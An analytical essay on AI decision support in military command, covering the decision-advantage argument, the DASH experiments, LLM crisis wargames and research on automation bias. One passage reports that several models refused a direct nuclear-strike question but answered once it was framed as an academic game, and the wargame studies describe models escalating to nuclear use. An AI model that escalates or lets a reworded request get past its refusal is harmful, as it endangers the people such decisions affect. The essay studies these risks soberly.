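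Some choices made in developing a system build in assumptions about people. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, discusses software that looks for threats by analyzing how people walk. If it was trained without examples of disabled people, it might flag a civilian with an unusual gait or a walking aid as a threat. Greipl therefore argues that human control has to cover a system's whole life, from the decision to buy it to the review after its use.

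Moving judgement in this way can also improve it. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. NATO staff can build their own applications on MSS NATO. AFCEA reports that there were fewer than 50 in June 2026, and that Colonel David of Task Force Maven expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. A planner who has moved brigades by rail may well write a better formula than a contractor would. But with hundreds of builders, a commander will find it harder to know whose formula produced the list in front of her.

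Engineers can also develop new tools quickly. At the Oxford wargame, engineers from the company Levato worked overnight on a workflow that turns one order into further orders and tasks for troops. David was delighted that it "didn't exist yesterday". That is fine in an experiment, but one night leaves little time to find out where the workflow fails.

### The case for decision advantage

Officers who favour these systems often speak of "decision advantage". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

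1. The side that decides faster gains.
2. AI makes deciding faster.
3. The quality of decisions does not fall.
4. Therefore, armed forces should adopt it.

The faster side clearly gains an advantage against a target that moves. If a missile launcher fires and drives away after ten minutes, a headquarters that needs twenty minutes to strike will hit an empty field. A slow staff may also finish a plan for a situation that no longer exists.

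In a crisis short of war, speed can do harm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders sometimes need to slow a problem down to allow time for calmer judgment. A brigade that reaches the river overnight might deter the column, or it might convince the opposing commander that NATO is about to attack. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. It also finds that using AI does not by itself make nuclear war more likely, because that risk depends on the damage on the ground.

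Faster planning also helps less when other steps cause most of the delay. Suppose the nation that owns the brigade needs 12 hours to agree to the move and the brigade needs 24 hours to drive there. Cutting planning from three hours to twenty minutes gets the brigade to the river in about 36 hours instead of 39.

**Does AI make deciding faster?** AI makes writing plans much faster, as the DASH results show. Press accounts of MSS NATO, such as Forsal's *Maven Smart System przyspieszy reakcję NATO*, also report that the system cuts a process of many hours to a few minutes, but they don't describe any test of this.

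Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force follows to produce an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). People also have to check the result. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, the ten plans that the machine wrote in eight seconds take twenty minutes to check, which is longer than the human staff took to write three. If she checks only the top three, she finishes in six minutes but depends on the ranking. The May 2026 experiment joined three functions into one workflow, and early results still showed a large gain in speed, so the time savings probably extend beyond a single step, but nobody has published a figure for the whole process.

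The best evidence that quality holds up when software generates courses of action comes from the third DASH experiment, held in September 2025 with American, British and Canadian operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. The tools had an advantage in memory, because people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents everyone received.

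Ohlund himself told Breaking Defense that the comparison put the humans at a disadvantage. The organisers chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and gave them to people who mostly knew air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for typical human performance. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

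A "viable" plan is one that could work, not necessarily the best plan or a wise one. The second experiment showed that machine errors can be hard to see. Major General Robert Claude, of the team behind the experiments, said that some plans failed in subtle ways, such as using the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Department of War described the same tools as about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because the human plans also contained errors.

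In some tasks, people should let the machine act without intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. The Navy has launched these aircraft many times and can tell at once whether a launch went well, but a commander facing forty vehicles on a Baltic road has no such record.

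Software can also lower a staff's error rate while increasing its total number of mistakes. A staff that makes ten decisions a day and gets 10% wrong makes one mistake a day. With software it might make sixty decisions a day and get only 5% wrong, which is three mistakes. That may be acceptable for fuel deliveries, but for strikes, supporters of the software would have to show that the additional correct strikes justify two more wrong ones a day.

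There is a good case for NATO to adopt AI decision support for drafting orders, comparing fuel needs and catching a launcher before it leaves. The case is much weaker for deciding whether to move a brigade towards a tense border, where speed may not help and a valid plan may still be a bad idea.

### Time to think

Supporters reasonably answer the worry about haste by saying that faster analysis leaves more time for deliberation. Kahn argues that, at its best, AI handles technical detail so that people can spend longer on higher-level choices, including whether an attack is lawful. Cobb made the same point at the Oxford wargame. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for DASH, said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but the article gives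 no figures.

Whether decision-support software gives a commander more time to think depends on how the headquarters uses the time it saves. Suppose she must decide within an hour and her staff need 45 minutes to prepare the options, which leaves her 15 minutes to think. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, she has 55. But if her staff use the software to bring her six decisions in that hour, she has at most ten minutes for each, less than she had before.

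The little evidence available suggests that AI support leads to more decisions. Sochia's team handled more taskings, and the 18th Airborne Corps is aiming for a thousand decisions an hour. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Denmark use more AI in command but warn that the volume of data could overwhelm human oversight. A commander could prevent this by setting a minimum time for certain decisions. The published accounts of the Air Force experiments do not report how long officers spent weighing each option, so they do not show whether the software gave anyone more time to think.

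### Can 20 people do the work of 2,000?

In July 2026, several news sites reported that MSS NATO lets about 20 operators do analysis that used to need around 2,000 specialists, but that figure predates NATO's system and describes something else. Ukraine's 24 Канал and Latvia's bb.lv, in *ИИ вместо тысяч аналитиков* (2026), both based their stories on an article in *The Times*.

According to Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps, the corps used the American Maven system and matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

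Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated this in 2024 as a claim about the corps. By April 2025 a looser version was being applied to NATO's purchase. AIN.UA's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), which cites the *Financial Times*, describes 20 to 50 soldiers replacing hundreds or even thousands. It is unclear how the exact figures got into the July 2026 stories. ИноСМИ's *В НАТО сделали "большое признание"* (2026), a Russian state outlet's translation of the *Times* article, includes the claim about hours becoming minutes but gives no staff numbers. Forsal's Polish summary doesn't give any either. The two other sites may have added them from earlier coverage, although the translation may also have left them out.

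The original comparison is also less precise than it sounds. CSET's researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The passage comparing the two cells does not define "performance", which could have meant targets per hour, the time from detection to approval or the share of correct identifications. The corps worked in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war.

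The two staff numbers may not count the same kind of people either. "Benefitted from" suggests the 2,000 included people outside the cell who supplied it with information. A matching count for the corps would include the people who produced its satellite data and computer-vision models, and the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. At least 21 companies helped build the system. The study supports the claim that a small cell with good software can do a great deal in an exercise, but it gives no ratio NATO could use to plan staffing.

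A smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake. In the Baltic case, anyone who handled the radar report on its way to the commander could have asked whether the vehicles were timber lorries.

### Language models in wargames

Language models already draft orders for officers, so their recommendations in a crisis matter. Researchers have mostly tested these recommendations by having models play governments.

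In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues used five off-the-shelf language models to play eight nations in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the models chose from 27 options ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* recounts that escalation rose at first in every scenario and with every model, and that no model brought it down during the game. Some of the increases were sudden, and a few went as far as nuclear weapons.

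Newer models do not seem to have solved this. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, 95% of the games included the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* cites that figure, then reports a different result from its own game.

In one simulated crisis, models played two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and set their own goals. The states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When one side was then given new tactical nuclear weapons, the models still found a way out of the crisis. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

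This suggests that the objective matters more than any tendency of the models to escalate. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a competing explanation, that models learn from texts with much about coercion and deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. The War on the Rocks article reports only a few runs of each version and acknowledges that it cannot determine which explanation is right. Its game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since Payne's models had set goals and chose from a menu, while the article's models could write any move.

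The wording of a request can also affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two invented countries competing for a resource. Each side picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. An officer who relies on a model to refuse a dangerous request may therefore find that it answers when the request is described differently.

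These experiments are weak evidence of what would happen in a NATO headquarters, and the 95% figure does not estimate how often AI advice would lead NATO to escalate. The models acted alone as heads of state, with no staff officer to question a move and no commander to reject it. A joint force commander chooses between brigades and has no authority to launch nuclear weapons.

A model's sensitivity to its objective matters for staff work because someone in the headquarters has to write that objective into the prompt. "Stop the column at the border" and "avoid a war over the column" could lead a model to rank different plans first, and a commander who sees only the plans cannot tell which instruction produced them. Researchers could measure the effect on commanders by giving several staffs the same crisis, changing only the objective in the model's prompt, and counting how often the commander's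 choice changes.

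## Automation bias: what it is and what it is not

Suppose the commander at Brunssum sends the brigade that the software ranked first, and it reaches the river without half its crews, who were on leave. Following a wrong recommendation does not by itself show automation bias. If the screen gave no date for the readiness record and nobody had time to call the brigade, she used the best information she had. But if she ignored a date on the screen showing that the record was a month old, she trusted the ranking more than she should have.

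Whether someone relies too much on a system depends on how accurate the system is. An officer who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong one time in twenty, but may still be acting sensibly. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means that people take the machine's answer instead of looking for themselves.

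This leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. Suppose the detector labels a crane lorry as a missile launcher. The picture is sharp enough to show the crane's hook and the analyst has a minute to look, but he still passes it on as a launcher.

An error of omission is a failure to notice or act on something because the system raised no alert. Suppose a second column is moving along a forest road and the software misses it because of snow, although its radar track appears on another screen. Before the headquarters had the software, the watch officer checked that screen every ten minutes, but tonight she has not looked at it since midnight. Omissions are harder to investigate because a log can show who approved the false launcher but has no entry for a column that nobody looked at.

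### Four problems that resemble it

**Algorithm aversion**, the opposite mistake, is rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. An analyst who has seen the detector label a crane as a launcher may stop trusting any of its detections, even though it is right more often than he is. If he rejects them in the first week of snow, whether he is being averse or prudent depends on whether the detector still outperforms him, and probably nobody has measured how well either performs in snow.

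*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust and reliance can differ, so a headquarters cannot determine whether officers rely on software appropriately by asking whether they trust it. In one experiment described in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but still relied on it.

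**Confirmation bias** means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. A commander who expects an attack sees "probable tank battalion" on her screen and accepts it at once. She may be deferring to the software, or she may be accepting the label because it fits her expectation. If she would have accepted "timber lorries" just as fast, the problem is automation bias, but if she would have asked for more evidence, it is confirmation bias.

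Some apparent automation bias may really be a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of a numerical score. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that people in their three studies were no more likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This does not rule out over-reliance on algorithms, since people may over-rely on human experts just as much. Romeo and Conti report that participants were more willing to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a teacher with a Dutch name and a similar score.

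**Loss of skill** shows when people work without the machine. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors who had begun to use AI routinely later found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes. An analyst who accepts the crane lorry as a launcher after a year of working with yellow boxes is a borderline case. Her supervisor could test her by showing her the same picture without the box. If she recognises the crane, she still has the skill but did not use it.

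**Obedience to a procedure** is the responsibility of whoever wrote the procedure, even when it looks like automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats over-reliance as a human error unless standing procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically. F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, are a borderline case. Kahn points out that their manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" but also to monitor the launch closely. A pilot who doesn't touch the stick is following the manual, but one who stops watching because the computer always gets it right is disobeying it and has made himself prone to an error of omission. In a headquarters, an order to approve every flag scored above 90% would produce the same approvals as automation bias, but retraining the officers would not help.

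### The 1999 experiment

The best-known early evidence is a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

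Across 100 events, the aid failed to give a needed prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

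But the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided group got 83.0 right and the unaided group 71.9. By subtraction, the aided group got 5.6 right on the twelve events where it failed, and the unaided group 11.8. With the aid, students gained about eleven correct responses where it worked and lost about six where it failed. If a mistake on one of those twelve had mattered twice as much as a mistake elsewhere, the students would have been better off without the aid. This split is rough because Skitka counted any reaction to an event on which the aid was silent as noticing it.

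Students using a simulator for course credit may not act as professional pilots would, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial with professional pilots. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of an engine fire were available. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

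### What later studies add

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers across fields, with a focus on healthcare, and found a "fairly robust and generic effect". They also noted that most research showed better overall performance with decision support, as in the 1999 experiment. Romeo and Conti's newer review covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants.

In one of those studies, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even the most experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

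*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a study in which pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. This rate cannot be compared with the much higher mammography figures, which cover only cases where the AI was wrong. The 560 assessments also include cases where the AI was right, and cases where it was wrong but the pathologist was already wrong too. The AI's advice led pathologists to correct a mistake of their own in 29 cases, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good.

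A fair test of automation bias also needs a control group that works without the machine, because some people would have made the same mistake unaided. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, complain that few studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with such a group.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They set the AI to label 80% of the items correctly. When its label was wrong, the tutors agreed with it 66% of the time and the public 76%. Without any label, the two groups got the same kinds of items wrong 52% and 54% of the time. The label therefore explains about 14 percentage points of the error rate for the tutors and 22 for the public, and the rest comes from the difficulty of the items.

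### Why people over-rely on machines

Saved effort is the best-supported explanation for automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Lyell and Coiera likewise found over-reliance in tasks where the machine's output was hard to verify. An analyst can confirm that a vehicle is a crane lorry by looking at it, but has to make a dozen phone calls to check a ranking of twelve brigades.

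**Divided attention** cannot fully explain automation bias, though it is the traditional explanation in aviation, where pilots do several things at once. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks, the system has generally been reliable and their shift is ending. But Lyell and Coiera found the bias in single tasks too, and in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* neither interruptions nor more complex prescriptions affected the number of errors. The aid in the 1999 experiment also did not free up much attention, since the students who had it steered no better and found the work just as hard.

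The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Pathologists working in a hurry gave up correct judgements as often as those who were not, about 7% of the time, though their mistakes were larger. In another study that Romeo and Conti describe, people with less time to make a final decision followed the AI's suggestion more closely, while those with more time to look at the problem before seeing the suggestion trusted themselves more. When people have time to think may therefore matter as much as how much time they have.

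**Diffused responsibility** means that people try less hard when they think someone or something else is also doing the task. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). However, they answered this question after the session, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made just as many errors. The second person also had to do multiplication problems, so the study tested the effect of a busy colleague rather than an attentive one. Most colleagues in a headquarters at night are busy. In the Baltic case, each person who handled the radar report could assume that someone else had checked it.

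### Steady accuracy and fewer checks

A more reliable system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues report Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one that varied between high and low accuracy. Researchers sometimes call this the accuracy paradox.

Suppose an analyst checks ten flags from a detector each shift. If the detector is wrong on one flag in five, he finds about two mistakes every shift and keeps checking. If it is wrong on one in a hundred, he finds about one mistake every ten shifts and may start to check less. This is partly sensible, since most checks would find nothing. It becomes automation bias when he stops checking even the flags where a mistake could kill somebody.

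Even when the paradox holds and users miss a larger share of a better system's mistakes, the total number that get through can still fall. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 flags in 100 and its user catches 12 of those mistakes, which leaves eight. If a better detector is wrong on two flags in 100 and its user catches neither, two mistakes get through.

Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, is right to be wary of the claim that users decide better with a worse AI, which some people base on an experiment with recruiters. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and only after the analysis added further controls. The recruiters had also read different descriptions of the two systems, which makes the cause hard to identify. NATO should not choose a worse detector to keep its analysts attentive.

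### Studies with language models

Older aids beeped or displayed a short message. Language models give reasons in fluent prose, and people seem to find them hard to resist.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong on particular questions. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure. In the third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds*.

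Feedback may matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. For students who never learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%.

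Deferring to the machine is less foolish than it sounds, because people had little reason to prefer their own answers. In a trial run, they got only 47% of these two-option questions right, slightly worse than chance. An intelligence officer is often in the same position, because she may not learn for months whether the column was on an exercise. If NATO moves a brigade and the column turns back, she may never learn whether it was going to attack.

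A staff officer should also be able to say that nobody knows. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that answered nearly all of these questions wrong. In their first experiment, 36% of answers were "I don't know" without the AI and 6% with it. In a later experiment, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they followed the AI somewhat less but still rarely said they didn't know.

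The researchers picked questions the model would get wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often AI advice is wrong. They suggest how "probable tank battalion" could become "tank battalion" without any new evidence.

Doctors have also shown the opposite problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors made little use of advice that was better than their own judgement, which looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, though some may not have known how to query the model.

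### When a human check helps

A human check improves a machine's decisions only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than he adds. Take a choice with two answers, such as "strike" and "do not strike", so that rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *d* the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and *r* the chance that he rejects a right one. The final decision is right if he accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one:

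accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without a reviewer, the accuracy is *a*. The review therefore helps only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *a* × *r*

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right, so *a* is 0.95. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 wrong ones corrects 25 mistakes. His review improves overall accuracy only if he rejects fewer than 25 of the 950 right ones, or about 2.6%. Shaw and Nave's participants caught 20% of wrong recommendations when they had no bonus or feedback. At that rate, he would correct only ten mistakes, and the limit would be about 1%.

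People often exceed such limits. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, *a* was 0.8. When shown only a label, the tutors rejected 34% of the wrong labels and were right 70.3% of the time overall. By the formula, they rejected about 21% of the right labels, against a limit of 8.5%. The members of the public rejected about 13%, against a limit of 6%. Both groups did slightly better than they had without the AI, but worse than the AI would have done alone.

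Carragher and Hancock (2022) found the same in five face-matching experiments in which people used an aid that was more than 90% accurate. People often failed to correct the aid even when its only mistakes were on pairs that nearly everyone gets right unaided.

So far mistakes in both directions have counted equally, which is wrong for strikes. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to strike, and that a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed one. The 25 wrongful strikes that the reviewer stops then count as much as 250 missed ones, so he can reject up to about 26% of the right recommendations and still do more good than harm. If the recommendations are all to hold fire, each right one that he overturns causes a wrongful strike, and his limit drops to about 0.26%. A headquarters could reasonably let one officer veto a strike but require several to overrule a recommendation to hold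 fire.

The value of a check also depends on the machine's accuracy. Only 32% of the flags from the missile-launcher detector described earlier were right, so a reviewer who catches half of the false flags does better than one who accepts every flag, even if he also rejects every true one. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer with the same catch rate does better only if he rejects fewer than about 0.5% of the true flags. If steady accuracy makes him less watchful, his catch rate *d* falls, and that limit falls with it.

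The formula covers only what the machine recommends, so it omits any launcher the machine never flagged. Most command decisions have more than two possible answers, and rejecting the wrong brigade does not tell the commander which one to send. The formula also ignores the value of the reviewer's time and of having a person who answers for the decision. It treats *d* as one fixed number, although a reviewer may spot every crane lorry and miss every decoy. The organisers of an exercise know which vehicles are really launchers and could measure *a*, *d* and *r* for each kind of target, but a headquarters at war would have to guess them.

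## What experiments show about soldiers and AI advice

Most participants in the experiments described so far were civilians, and soldiers may behave differently. Soldiers often have to decide fast, which could make them rely on a machine too readily, but they also train for decisions in which a mistake can kill somebody, which could make them check its advice more. Kahn and colleagues tested both possibilities with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

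### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In May 2025 the cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, using the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of these features obscured. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

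The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the five easier rounds, a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and civilians in 9.0%.

The same article also gives 8.3% and 18.2% for this error, based on a regression (a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups). The two pairs of figures differ but don't conflict, because they are percentages of different totals.

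| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if half were wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower pair of figures includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The regression counts only rounds with wrong advice, so 8.3% is the better estimate of how often a cadet is misled by a wrong recommendation.

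Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are hard to interpret and may not mean that either group rejected nearly half of the good advice it got. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The article's total of 516 is so close that it probably includes every round with advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who recognised a friendly aircraft, heard the AI call it friendly and kept her answer would then count as averse. The researchers also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

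The AI in the experiment was right only about half the time, no better than chance, and the participants did not know this. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so they would probably have done best by ignoring the advice. They changed their answers less often than civilians did, regardless of the adviser. But they did respond to how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, cadets who kept their own answers would have made far more mistakes than those who followed its advice.

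### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training makes cadets better judges of AI advice, though they say they cannot prove it. Defense One (2026) wrote, less cautiously, that the academy's efforts "seemed to work". Some evidence supports the suggestion. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as civilians on questions about how AI works. They were also more enthusiastic about its benefits but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

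The regression does not support the idea that knowing about AI protected people from errors. A person's AI background, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, did not predict who followed wrong advice. Being at West Point did predict it, but West Point differs from the comparison group in much more than its AI teaching. The academy selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny bonus on their course grade.

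The civilians' practice scores are another reason for doubt. With no time limit, they got 52% right, when guessing would give about 50%. Many of them may not have understood the task or cared about it, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill.

The civilians also took the test in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on the year. They are right about the task, but people's feelings about AI advice may well have changed in those three years.

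The gap between these two groups is real. The most likely explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and took it more seriously, and that their AI teaching also played a part, though this design cannot measure how much. To measure that, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of a class about AI before the test and the other half afterwards.

The experiment did not cover errors of omission. When no advice came, the participant's first answer stood, so a lack of advice could not cause anyone to fail to act. The task also differs greatly from staff work. A 22-year-old had ten seconds to identify an aircraft, while a colonel in Brunssum comparing brigades might have twenty minutes and a telephone to consult others.

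### A little knowledge

The civilians came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, those who know a little to trust it too much, and those who know a lot to judge it about right.

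The results roughly follow that pattern. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most.

This curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure over-trust alone. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experienced people resist bad advice, good advice or both. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in an appendix, on people who had done badly in the practice rounds. In this group, the share of correct decisions about whether to follow the AI rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

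The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both knowledge questions fully right. The curve compares different people at one moment, so it does not show that a person's reliance rises and then falls as they learn.

If the curve is real, it weakens one objection to the training explanation. The West Point regression tested for a straight-line link between AI background and errors, and a straight line fitted to data that rise and then fall can come out flat. The curve would also be a problem for NATO, because a short introductory course could leave officers more trusting of AI than no course at all.

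### When the advice is to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a test with higher imagined stakes than labeling pictures. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments on it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Aversion shrank when the system explained its recommendations.

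This is the largest military sample in any of these experiments, and it counts against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever the AI recommends. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier on Security, the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts. The results don't settle whether the soldiers were right to hold back, because that depends on whether the AI or the analysts were more reliable. Explanations help only if they enable people to tell good strikes from bad ones, since a persuasive explanation can also lead them to approve a bad one. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would over the two-hundredth target of a night shift.

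An earlier pair of experiments found the opposite problem among civilians doing a simulated military task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify threats, then gave them a robot's randomly chosen opinion. Accuracy fell by about 20%. People changed their minds more easily after calling somebody an enemy than after calling somebody a civilian ally, so they were easier to dissuade from killing than to persuade to kill.

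People may resist a machine's advice to strike but accept its advice to hold fire. This could explain why Israeli soldiers were averse to strike recommendations while other people over-trusted random advice. If so, the more likely error in a headquarters would be to let a real missile launcher go because the software classified it as a lorry. No experiment seems to have tested this on military staff.

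Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force and concluded that users sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data.

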